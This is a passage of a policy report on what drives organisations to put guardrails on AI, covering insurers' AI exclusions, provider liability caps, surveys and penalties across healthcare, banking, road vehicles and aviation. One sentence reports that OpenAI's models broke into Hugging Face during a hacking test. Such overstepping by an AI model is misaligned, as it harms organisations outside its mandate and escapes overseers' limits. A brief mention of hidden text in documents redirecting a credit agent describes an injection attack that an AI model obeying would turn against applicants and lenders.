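A detailed history can show that something happened, and sometimes how. The histories of the blackout and the Boeing case each reveal something that no statistical study of injuries could. The 2005 law adopted the industry's draft, which is good evidence that lobbying shaped the grid standards and that the blackout created a political opportunity to adopt them. The dates in the Boeing case show that a criminal fine did not cause the redesign of MCAS.

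Histories are a poor guide to how often accidents lead to guardrails. If 100 serious failures occur and ten lead to new rules, anyone who works backwards from those rules will find an accident behind each one and may conclude that accidents reliably produce rules, even though 90 of the failures produced none. The five cases here have the same problem, since most are famous partly because of what followed.

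The Institute for Security and Technology's *Navigating AI Compliance, Part 1* examined 11 past compliance failures in industries such as nuclear power and finance. It traced some to executives who were not committed to compliance, and others to poor procedures or mistakes in carrying them out. These causes are plausible, but a study of failures alone cannot show how many companies had the same weaknesses and avoided an accident.

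Case histories are also weak evidence of whether a rule worked. No blackout on the scale of 2003 has hit the north-eastern grid since the standards became enforceable in 2007, but the two great blackouts of 1965 and 2003 were 38 years apart. If such blackouts happen at random about once every 38 years, the chance of avoiding one in the 19 years since 2007 would be roughly 60% even if the standards had done nothing.

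A better test would start by listing failures above a certain size, before checking which ones led to a rule. Transport comes close to such a list, because the US National Transportation Safety Board records whether regulators and companies adopt each of its recommendations. AI has no equally complete record. PM&C's review mentions comparable incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic agents outside Australia, but the public knows about them because the companies chose to disclose them. A reporting duty like the one Australia plans could supply the missing cases, including near misses that nobody acted on.

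## What insurers, contracts and surveys show about demand for guardrails

An insurer can require a guardrail before any accident, without waiting for a regulator. In 2026, however, large American insurers mostly sought permission to exclude AI from their policies, and only a few small specialists offered cover to companies that could show they controlled their AI systems. Providers' contracts also leave most losses with deployers. Deployers may therefore bear more of the cost of AI accidents than they realise, and they need to know about that cost before it can lead them to add guardrails.

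### How insurance could lead to guardrails

In the earlier economic example, a company's AI agent had a 2% yearly chance of causing €200 million of harm, and a €2 million guardrail would have cut that chance to 0.5%. Suppose the company insures itself against the full €200 million. An insurer that can tell whether the guardrail is in place will charge about €4 million a year without it and €1 million with it, plus costs and profit. The guardrail saves about €3 million a year in premiums, more than it costs, so the company buys it.

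An insurer that cannot tell whether a company has guardrails has to charge the same premium with or without them. The insurer also pays for accidents, so the company saves nothing by being careful. Taking less care because someone else bears the loss is called moral hazard, and it could leave an insured company with fewer guardrails than an uninsured one.

Insurers have several ways to prevent this. A hospital's insurance policy could require a dose limit that the ordering agent cannot exceed. The insurer could send an inspector to test the limit by entering dangerous orders. It could also refuse to pay for an overdose if the hospital had switched the limit off, though it would need logs to prove this. These terms would make the limit an enforceable guardrail even if no law required it.

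Insurers can also set a deductible, the first part of any loss, which the customer pays. This does little to encourage guardrails against rare accidents. With a €20 million deductible, the guardrail saves the company only €0.3 million a year. The guardrail would pay for itself only if the deductible exceeded about €133 million, which would leave less than a third of the loss insured.

Insurance could also help with judgment-proof companies, but probably only if the law requires them to buy it. A company with €50 million of assets expects to lose €1 million a year without insurance, so it has little reason to pay €4 million for full cover. If it had to be fully insured, the guardrail would save it €3 million in premiums, the same as for a richer company.

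Premiums reflect only the damages that companies have to pay. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on Californian AI policy, argues that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. If many victims never file claims, premiums stay low and insured companies save less by adding guardrails.

Insurers have sometimes created safety standards that governments later adopted. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and states and cities have written its model codes into law. That history comes from *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety regulator did, and lobbied for compulsory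 airbags.

### Whether older kinds of insurance reduced harm

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the evidence on when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but the company did not fund the research.

Trout concludes that insurance works best against rare catastrophes, and studies of pollution insurance give this some support. Insurance for small, frequent pollution helped only weakly at best and sometimes seems to have made firms more careless, while insurance for disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced them. An insurer can pay small claims and adjust its prices later, but one very large claim could bankrupt it, so it has more reason to inspect a customer before covering that risk.

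Monitoring can also help. American drivers who let their insurer track their driving in exchange for a possible discount became 30% safer. But the drivers who volunteered were already safer than average, so the result does not show how monitoring would affect reckless drivers. A hospital could similarly let an insurer read its AI agent's logs.

Insurers can cut their losses without preventing harm by helping customers avoid lawsuits. Trout cites research showing that insurers covering employers against employees' discrimination claims mainly coached them on how not to be sued. Trout considers this the worst way for insurance to fail, and argues that clear, strict liability makes it less likely because lawyers have less to argue about.

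Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to fail in much the same way as cyber insurance, which they think did little to improve security. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had poor data. An unexpected surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums.

Cyber insurers also struggled to tell how well a customer protected itself. They relied on long questionnaires, which often missed how a company had configured its safeguards. They set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security saved little. Insurers could have inspected more closely, but brokers and customers wanted a quick process and could go to a competitor.

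Insurers learned less from claims than they could have. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes did not want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because a victim could use the record in court. An AI insurer whose lawyers did the same might pay for fifty overdoses without learning whether a dose limit would have prevented them.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more positive about cyber insurance. It credits insurers' caution in the 2010s with making it standard to use multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in. Both accounts could be right, because insurers can spread a simple safeguard by asking about it on a form, even if they cannot tell whether a customer has set it up properly. Similarly, they might get most hospitals to say that their agents have a dose limit without finding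 out which limits staff can override.

In a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout argues for "engagement and intervention" rather than "blind optimism". Trout proposes a law requiring the few companies that build the most advanced models to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer they own together. Schwarcz and Wolff, by contrast, describe an ordinary market with thousands of customers and competing insurers.

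Hospitals and banks that deploy AI are closer to the market Schwarcz and Wolff describe. Trout's own analysis suggests that insurers would give them little attention, because insurers spend far more effort on a few large policies than on many small ones. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million receive disproportionate scrutiny. The specialist AI policies that CSIS describes cover at most $25 million to $50 million.

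Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to gather data. Wrong drug doses meet this condition only partly, because hospitals record many of them but often cannot tell what caused the patient's injury.

### What insurers did in 2026

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI accidents by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which is owned by the data company Verisk and writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI from a company's general liability policy.

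Joe Lam, who helped write the AI exclusions at Verisk, defended them in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), arguing that an insurer that cannot exclude a risk it does not understand might refuse the customer altogether. This is a fair point for a company that barely uses AI, but it offers little to a company whose main risk is AI.

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed to exclude AI in 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among them, and state regulators approved more than 80% of such requests. Both sources take the approval figure from The Information, a technology news site.

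*Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big “I”, reports a lower approval rate of just over 41% for January to late April, and a rejection rate below 1%. If the remaining requests were still pending, regulators had approved at least 97% of those they had decided. The few rejections mostly concerned wording that was too broad or did not define generative AI, so regulators do not seem to object to the exclusions in principle.

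*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force. One insurer could create dozens of records by filing the same form in every state, so the figures don't measure how many insurers or customers have these exclusions.

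Nobody seems to know how many customers have an exclusion in their policy, and Lam did not know how many insurers were adopting Verisk's forms. Big “I” warns that insurers often file a form to keep it in reserve, and CSIS notes that AIG obtained the option but says it has no current plans to use it. Outside the United States, Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have gone from "discussing to implementing" exclusions, which suggests at least some are using them.

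Most of the AI lawsuits that worry insurers don't involve the accidents that guardrails in hospitals or power grids would prevent. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits rose almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. Patents accounted for 11.9% of the cases, copyright for 11.2%, and privacy and similar personal claims for 10.2%. An insurer worried mainly about copyright claims has little reason to offer a discount for a guardrail such as a dose limit.

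John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, told investors in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date". He also wants insurers to take a more nuanced approach, according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it would lose business if insurers withdrew it.

### Specialist insurers and regulation by withdrawal

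A few insurers make AI cover depend on guardrails or something close to them. AIUC, Trout's employer, covers up to $50 million if a customer's AI agent passes certification against a safety standard, with outside tests every quarter. Munich Re agrees on an accuracy target or error rate with the customer and pays if the system misses it. It also did its own evaluation of an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring the tool's performance. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance, which is closer to the questionnaires that failed in cyber insurance.

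These products remain small, and some exclude the deployers who most need them. AXA XL offers a generative AI extension to its cyber policy for companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not for users of outside services such as ChatGPT. An insurer can more easily check a model that its customer controls. A hospital that buys a finished ordering agent has less control over the model and probably less information to give an insurer.

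CSIS argues that American insurers are regulating AI "by withdrawal". In earlier industries, insurers offered cover to customers who met certain conditions, and those conditions became safety standards. With AI, most insurers have sought exclusions without saying what a customer could do to regain cover. An exclusion such as CG 40 47 applies equally to a hospital with a firm dose limit and one without, so neither can lower its premium by adding guardrails.

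The CSIS report is convincing about the exclusions but goes too far in treating insurers as the main regulator of AI. CSIS acknowledges that most existing policies still cover AI, and many insurers have so far obtained only the right to exclude it. CSIS also claims that insurers determined how companies practiced cybersecurity, but later accepts much of Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence that insurers failed to discipline their customers.

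CSIS recommends that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, sponsored the CSIS research. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 allowing up to five such organisations from July 2027, and courts will give weight to their findings. Their findings could give insurers the information they lack, provided that the organisations test whether guardrails work and do not just read companies' policies.

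### Why one shared model is hard to insure

Insurance depends on most customers not having an accident at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 200 hospitals, each with a 2% yearly chance of a €10 million claim. It expects four claims a year, or €40 million, so it needs an average premium of €200,000. If the accidents are independent, the chance of more than ten claims in a year is less than 1 in 300, so an insurer with €100 million available can almost always pay.

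Now suppose all 200 hospitals use the same ordering agent, and every accident comes from a fault in that agent. The average cost is still €40 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and €2 billion, or fifty years of premiums, about once in fifty years. Signing up more hospitals no longer makes the total more predictable, as it did in the first case, and only makes the rare loss larger.

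CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers cannot afford a provider's mistake that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses". In Lyons's manufacturing example, an AI inspection system passes a whole faulty production run, turning one defect into thousands of identical claims. The experiments on shared models suggest that hospitals using different products might not be fully independent either.

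An insurer can protect itself by offering low coverage limits, but that leaves most of a catastrophe uninsured. If a common fault did €2 billion of harm, a $50 million policy for the provider would cover about 2.5% of it, ignoring exchange rates. Schwarcz and Wolff report that cyber insurers, which faced similar risks from shared software and cloud services, responded with high deductibles and caution about how much they covered.

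Shared products make inspection cheaper for an insurer. It could test the ordering agent once and use the results for all 200 hospitals, though it would still have to check how each hospital had configured the agent. An insurer that covered most of the hospitals would also have a strong reason to demand staged updates.

Governments have taken on part of similar risks before. Under the American nuclear liability system, private insurers pay first, reactor operators share the next part of the loss, and the government backs both. CSIS proposes preparing something similar for AI. Trout notes that nuclear operators set up effective joint safety oversight only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, even though the law already made them share the cost of a large accident. Having to share losses may therefore be too weak an incentive for companies to inspect one another.

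CSIS reports that in May 2026 the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey predicted that worries about insuring AI would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that insurers are paying some AI claims under ordinary policies, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyber insurance. Their prediction seems plausible for ordinary errors, but cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and a market that pays claims does not necessarily prevent them.

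### How deployers might respond to exclusions

Excluding AI from an insurance policy can encourage guardrails by removing moral hazard. If an insurer charges the same premium with or without a guardrail, a rich company has no financial reason to buy one. Once the insurer excludes AI, the company bears the whole loss and buys the guardrail. A company with too few assets to pay a court judgment may still decline. Exclusions should therefore produce the most guardrails at large companies that know they have lost cover.

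A deployer might instead stop using AI. CSIS suggests that many businesses treat uninsurable activities as prohibited, and compares AI with the tankers that stopped carrying most Iranian oil in 2012 after sanctions cut off their insurance. But tankers need proof of insurance to enter most major oil ports, and no equivalent check stops a company from using an uninsured AI agent. Customers sometimes refuse suppliers without suitable insurance, which could have a similar effect in some industries.

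There is little sign so far that exclusions have reduced AI use. Rosanes cites a ServiceTitan poll of more than 1,000 people in the contracting industry, in which 38% of contractors reported a measurable business effect from AI, up from 17% in 2025. This is weak evidence, because ServiceTitan sells software to contractors and many contractors may not yet have renewed their policies.

A company could also carry the risk without knowing it. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, reports this view from Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to give underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, warns insurance brokers that most of their clients have not checked whether they are covered. These warnings come from people with a commercial interest in the problem or from the trade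 press that serves them, so they are poor evidence of how common the problem is.

Rosanes explains that a builder who used AI for one cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim connected to that estimate, even if they did the rest of the job without AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley has a broader exclusion, for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a customer could lose cover because a claimant mentioned AI, whether or not AI caused the harm.

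Hospitals may be less exposed to Verisk's forms than builders are, because the forms apply to general liability and a claim over an overdose would normally fall under a hospital's malpractice policy. CSIS reproduces an assessment by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That number exaggerates the gap in cover, because a company needs only one policy to cover each risk. The assessment also found that cover for bodily injury from AI defects was still available.

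Exclusions could discourage hospitals from keeping detailed logs of what an AI agent did, which are a useful guardrail. If an insurer can refuse a claim because AI contributed to the loss, the logs may help the insurer more than the hospital. A hospital that relied on such a policy would have a reason to record less, although it would then find it harder to recover money from the AI provider.

Insurers could at least end the confusion by stating in every policy whether it covers AI. Lloyd's of London required its insurers to do this for cyber risks in stages from 2020, and CSIS recommends the same for AI. A hospital that knew it had no cover could then buy some, add guardrails or decide not to use the AI agent.

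### Who bears the loss under AI contracts

Most AI providers limit what their business customers can claim from them. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard terms, which cap OpenAI's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and reports that Anthropic and others offer comparable terms. These providers protect customers against some intellectual property claims, but that protection does not cover injuries, discrimination or fines.

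Suppose each of the 200 hospitals pays a provider €100,000 a year, and a shared fault does €10 million of harm at each one. Under such a cap, each hospital can recover at most 1% of its loss, so the provider owes the hospitals at most €20 million for €2 billion of harm. A guardrail that cut the yearly chance of this accident from 2% to 0.5% would reduce expected harm by €30 million a year, but the provider's expected payments to hospitals by only €0.3 million.

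The contract's liability cap does not bind patients, who did not sign it and could still sue the provider over a defective product. It mainly determines who pays if patients sue the hospital, so it gives the hospital more reason to add guardrails and the provider less. This is a problem if only the provider can fix the model.

CSIS reports that even large customers routinely accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because so few companies sell the most advanced models. Smaller customers have less bargaining power and fewer assets. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, also found in a study of British contracts that standard clauses shift liability away from large model vendors.

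Apart from their bargaining power, providers have these terms because a provider that accepted unlimited liability to every customer could owe far more than it could pay. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, much less than the €2 billion in the example.

Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner that American hospitals are in a "standoff" with AI laboratories over who will control AI agents and who will be responsible for them. Hospitals particularly fear that an agent could leave their protected systems and expose patients' records. If hospitals refuse to deploy agents until a laboratory accepts some liability, the laboratory has a commercial reason to add guardrails before any patient sues.

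The American Medical Association wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to understand and prevent the harm. That would usually be the model's provider if the model misreads doses, but it would be the hospital if the hospital had switched off a dose limit. Contracts with a single liability cap for every kind of failure do not make this distinction.

Anderson sees signs that some technology companies will accept some of the risk. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has obtained malpractice insurance, and the state is considering shared liability. Renewing a prescription is a narrower task than choosing a new drug, so an insurer can probably assess the risk more easily. But Anderson is the only source for the standoff, and neither the standoff nor Doctronic's insurance shows what guardrails the parties have agreed to.

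Contracts also don't protect organisations that have no contract with the AI provider. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. CSIS reports that the two companies had no contract. Hugging Face asked for a full log of what the agents did and for $100 million of computing power to help defend the wider community, and OpenAI had not agreed. Only liability or regulation can give a provider a legal reason to protect organisations it has no contract with.

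### What surveys reveal about motives

Surveys could help show whether organisations add guardrails because they fear penalties or for other reasons, such as protecting patients or keeping customers. The questions in the two surveys CSIS draws on were about insurance instead.

The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90% said they needed cover tailored to AI threats, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. CSIS gives no response rate for the survey, and the Geneva Association represents insurers, who would benefit from strong demand.

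The answers suggest that companies worry about the cost of AI failures, but not that they want guardrails. A company that will pay 10% more to transfer a risk might be unwilling to pay anything to reduce it. Respondents can also say yes to a question about price without committing to anything, whereas a company that buys cover from AIUC has to pass tests. The number of companies that accept such conditions would be better evidence of demand for guardrails than stated willingness to pay.

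The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in the London insurance market in mid-2025. Among underwriters, 86% expected their customers to use more AI over the next two to three years. The association acknowledged that most answers reflected opinions rather than data, because insurers often do not know whether a customer uses AI. Without that information, insurers cannot reward customers for having guardrails.

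Researchers surveying motives would need to ask about a particular guardrail, because "AI controls" could mean anything from a dose limit to a policy document. They could ask a hospital when it added a dose limit, who proposed it and what else the hospital considered, before mentioning fines or lawsuits. If "legal compliance" were the first option offered, many respondents would probably choose it even when their doctors had demanded the limit. Answers would also depend on the respondent's job, since compliance officers deal with regulators and pharmacists see the wrong doses.

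Even honest answers could mislead, because a manager may not know what the hospital would have done without the threat of a penalty. Comparing hospitals that face different penalties or insurance terms would help show this. Insurers could set up such a comparison by offering some hospitals a discount for a tested dose limit before offering it to others, then counting how many in each group installed one.

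## How the pressures compare across healthcare, finance, transport and energy

Legal pressure on companies to limit their AI is strongest in aviation, because no airliner can carry passengers until a regulator has approved its design. Cascading failures are most dangerous in electricity, but power companies pay for very little of the damage a blackout does to their customers. In health care, fines are small, but a hospital can owe a single patient millions, and an error in a shared product can affect thousands of patients before anyone notices.

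The table compares five sectors, mostly under American rules because American agencies publish exact maximum fines. The EU AI Act's guardrail requirements will apply to parts of several sectors from December 2027.

| Sector | Largest penalty or loss of permission | Who pays when AI causes harm | How far and fast an error can spread | Chance of detection | Guardrails already compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
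| Healthcare | $2.4 million per proceeding for a device maker; loss of public insurance payments for a hospital | The hospital and its insurer, or patients who never claim | To every hospital with the same product, over months or years | Low for single errors | Control of changes to some AI devices; access limits and logs for patient records |
| Banking and markets | $2.5 million a day; loss of licence | The firm for trading losses; often the customer for a wrong refusal of credit | Across a market in minutes; through lending over years | High for trading losses, low for unfair lending | Automatic limits on brokers' orders; accurate reasons for refusing credit |
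| Road vehicles | $139 million per related series of violations; recall; loss of a driverless permit | Carmakers, drivers and their insurers | One crash at a time, but the same fault across a whole fleet | High for crashes, lower for their causes | For driverless cars in California, limits on where they drive, a safe stop and a data recorder |
| Aviation | Grounding; $75,000 per violation, or $1.2 million for hiding safety information | Airlines and manufacturers | One aircraft at a time, but the same fault across a model | Very high | No single fault may cause a catastrophe; two people approve each airline flight |
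| Electricity | $1.6 million per violation per day | Mostly customers | Across a region in minutes | Very high for blackouts, lower for near misses | Reserve power, half-hourly checks and certified operators |

The 2025 dollar amounts still apply. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, Vought (2026) told federal agencies to skip that year's increase because a government shutdown had left them without the price data the law requires.

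### Healthcare

American law sets low fines for companies that make medical AI. The US health department's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) lists a maximum of $35,466 for each violation of device law and $2,364,503 for all the violations in one proceeding. If the provider of the ordering agent broke a rule once at each of its 200 hospitals, it could owe $7.1 million without the cap, but at most $2,364,503 with it, or about $11,800 per hospital. The cap therefore reduces the fine per violation most when failures are correlated across hospitals.

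The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the stronger power to keep a device off the market. But much hospital AI never reaches the FDA. American law exempts some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the basis of each recommendation themselves. An agent that placed orders without human approval would not qualify, so a provider can sometimes avoid device regulation just by adding that approval.

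In 2018 the FDA authorised an AI device that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a doctor reading the images. The FDA's rule for such devices requires clinical evidence of accuracy, training for users, and a written protocol that identifies which technical changes could significantly affect safety. The protocol makes it harder for a provider to switch to a new model that no one has checked. A hospital that rents a general-purpose agent not covered by device law has this protection only if its contract provides it.

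The retinal device answers one narrow question, but medical agents can do broader work. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 300 studies of these agents, mainly in imaging, and sorted the agents into three levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, an agent suggests and a clinician decides. At the middle level, the agent plans the work and uses other software, but a clinician reviews the result before anyone acts on it. At the highest level, the agent runs the whole workflow and calls a person only for exceptions. The survey found no system that fully does this, so most medical agents still have a clinician who can catch a mistake and be blamed for it.

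Health privacy law has separate fines. HIPAA Journal lists fines of $145 to $73,011 for a violation that the organisation did not know about, with a yearly cap of $2,190,294. But Mercer's *HHS adjusts 2026 HIPAA, certain ACA and MSP monetary penalties* says that in 2019 the health department announced much lower yearly caps for most violations, starting at $25,000 before inflation for those the organisation did not know about. The department has not included these lower caps in its published amounts, so the most a hospital could owe in a year depends on which set of caps is used.

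Privacy law makes some guardrails compulsory. A hospital must control which people and programs can open electronic patient records, and must log what they do there. An AI agent that orders medication needs both guardrails. However, if it orders 50 milligrams instead of 5, it breaks no privacy rule, and the logs help only if somebody investigates the overdose.

The worst penalty for a hospital would be exclusion from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. Few hospitals could survive that, and closing one would hurt the patients the regulator wants to protect. Regulators therefore rarely impose this penalty, and managers have little reason to expect it over an AI system.

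Most of the legal pressure on hospitals comes from negligence claims. In PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can't Outsource AI Accountability* (2026), the health-care lawyer Alaap Shah argues that older laws apply to AI even if they weren't written with it in mind. He is surely right, and a badly injured patient can win a very large award. But few patients injured by negligence receive any money, so the average injury costs the hospital little. The harm from a wrong dose is also easy to mistake for the illness the drug was meant to treat.

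Medical errors usually spread through shared products, and they spread slowly, which gives people more time to intervene. But the mistakes in QRISK2 lasted up to seven years because no single practice could see the pattern.

### Banking and financial markets

On 17 April 2026, American bank regulators issued SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on models since 2011 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance leaves out the AI agents that banks are starting to use. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

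The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes sound ways to control "model risk", the chance of losing money through decisions based on a model's output. Banks should generally test a model before using it, monitor it afterwards, and have independent experts who can force changes. They should also look for shared data or assumptions that could make several models fail together (correlated failure).

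The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI in a footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and say only that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for such systems. Banks therefore get several pages of advice on testing a traditional credit-scoring model, but only one sentence on controls for an agent that reads an applicant's documents and decides what to check next.

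The guidance is also advisory. Regulators will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to a broken law or an unsafe practice. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the agencies were planning in July to ask for information about generative and agentic AI. That request could lead to guidance later, but it would not itself restrict AI agents.

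Fines for banks can be large if a violation lasts. The FDIC's *Notice of Inflation Adjustments for Civil Money Penalties* (2025), from the agency that insures American bank deposits, sets daily maximums of $12,567, $62,829 and $2,513,215 for the main group of violations. The highest is capped at 1% of a bank's assets, so it is lower for banks with less than about $251 million in assets. Regulators can use it only for knowing misconduct, so a bank that carelessly failed to test an agent would more likely face one of the lower two.

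Frequent inspections make up for some of this. Federal law requires a full examination of most banks every 12 to 18 months. If inspectors come every year instead of one year in ten, and always notice a missing guardrail, the fine needed in the earlier example falls from €20 million to just above €2 million. Ignoring exchange rates, fines at the middle daily maximum would reach that sum in 32 days. But frequent inspections help only if examiners check AI agents and can tell whether a guardrail is missing.

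*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents already in use that check the identity of people applying for consumer credit. For about four in five applicants, the agents cut the process from several days to less than one. Under American law, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons that match the factors it used. The lender therefore needs a record of what each agent contributed to the decision.

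None of the agent software that Guda and colleagues used produced such a record by default. Auditors had logs of the agents' actions but could not connect them to individual applicants. An outdated policy also remained in the agents' reference library, so the agents kept asking some customers for checks that the lender no longer required. Internal audits and routine observation, rather than simulated attacks, found most of these problems. These are the builders' own accounts of one system, but they show that a legal duty exposed a weak guardrail before any customer sued.

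A lender can be penalised for giving an inaccurate reason for refusing credit even if the inaccuracy harms no one. If hidden text in an applicant's document changes how an AI agent assesses it, the lender may send a refusal based on factors it did not know about. This breaks the law even if the applicant would have been refused anyway. Lawsuits add only modest pressure, since American credit law caps punitive damages in a class action at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is lower.

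Checks on individual agents can also miss discrimination by the whole system. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) shows how with a simple model. Suppose two applicants are equally likely to repay and both deserve a score of 700, but one has a short credit history. Each agent subtracts a margin for uncertainty, 10 points for a long history and 40 for a short one. If the pass mark is 680, the bank approves the applicant with the long history, who scores 690, and refuses the other, who scores 660.

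Every agent treats equal adjusted scores equally, so each passes its own fairness check, but the bank still refuses many reliable people because it knows less about them. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who work at the Spanish bank Santander, built their simulations to demonstrate this mechanism, so the simulations cannot show how often it happens. A regulator would have to examine a bank's decisions as a whole to find the problem.

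Trading has a much firmer guardrail because the market access rule's automatic limits apply to a broker's orders whatever software produced them. Brokers also have a strong financial reason to obey the rule, since they usually bear much of the loss from a trading error, as Knight Capital did.

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) reports that the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy requires human approval or oversight when banks use AI to approve credit, new accounts, withdrawals or transfers. This covers more of a bank's daily work than the American rules do. But a person who had to approve every transfer would soon stop reading them, so the policy's effect depends on how banks carry it out.

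The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and covers a bank's technology, including AI it rents as a digital service. A bank must test its systems, keep backups, plan how to leave an important supplier and consider whether it depends too heavily on one. It must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than a day after discovering it.

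DORA gives banks a reason to install fallbacks and logs, but it does not require them to limit what an AI agent may do. Member states set the fines for banks. European supervisors can directly oversee technology suppliers they consider critical, and can charge an uncooperative supplier up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover a day for up to six months. For a supplier with an annual turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is about €27,000 a day, or €5 million in total.

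### Road vehicles

Fines on carmakers in the United States are capped, so the maximum fine per car shrinks when a violation affects many cars. eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49*, part of the online edition of federal regulations, sets a maximum of $27,874 for each violation and counts every vehicle separately. It limits the total for a related series of violations to $139,356,994, which a carmaker reaches at 5,000 vehicles. If the same violation affected two million cars, about as many as Tesla recalled over Autopilot in 2023, the maximum would be about $70 a car.

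Software makes this cap more important because an update can put the same AI fault into every car of a model overnight, whereas a mechanical fault might affect only the cars from one factory. Each crash is still a separate event, so this is a correlated failure rather than a cascade. The carmaker can often fix the fault just as quickly with another update.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval before selling them. The system relies on regulators finding faults once the cars are in use. If a safety defect appears, the maker must report it and repair the cars for free. Carmakers must also report serious crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, usually within days, so regulators learn about AI failures on the road much sooner than about those in hospitals.

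Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. To get permission to do this in California, a company must design its cars so that they cannot drive themselves outside the places and conditions it has declared. The cars must also be able to reach a safe state if something fails, stay in contact with a remote operator, and record the 30 seconds before a collision.

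These rules require hard limits, fallbacks and logs, and the state can suspend the permit of a company whose cars prove unsafe. The company must also show that it can pay $5 million in damages, which helps with the judgment-proof problem, although Cruise's reported settlement with a single pedestrian was larger. The rules did not prevent a fault shared by Waymo's cars. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 of them after some had passed stopped school buses.

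A driver-assistance system needs no such permit, because the law treats the person behind the wheel as the driver. California therefore requires geofencing for robotaxis but not for ordinary cars with driver assistance, which far more people use. After the verdict against Tesla, a carmaker that omits geofencing risks heavy damages, but only if a victim can afford years of litigation and obtain the car's data.

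### Aviation

Fines contribute little to the pressure on aviation. The Department of Transportation's *Revisions to Civil Penalty Amounts, 2025* (2024) raised the general maximum for companies from $41,577 to $75,000 per violation. A manufacturer that knowingly withholds safety-critical information from the regulator, or leaves certain information out of the flight manual, can owe $1,212,278. A fine of that size would have added almost nothing to what the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing.

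Grounding matters far more, because a manufacturer cannot deliver an airliner and an airline cannot fly it without the regulator's approval. Aviation is also the only one of the five sectors where the law routinely requires companies to show that a design can survive a fault before it is used. American rules for large aircraft require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe and that catastrophic failures be extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as about one in a billion flight hours.

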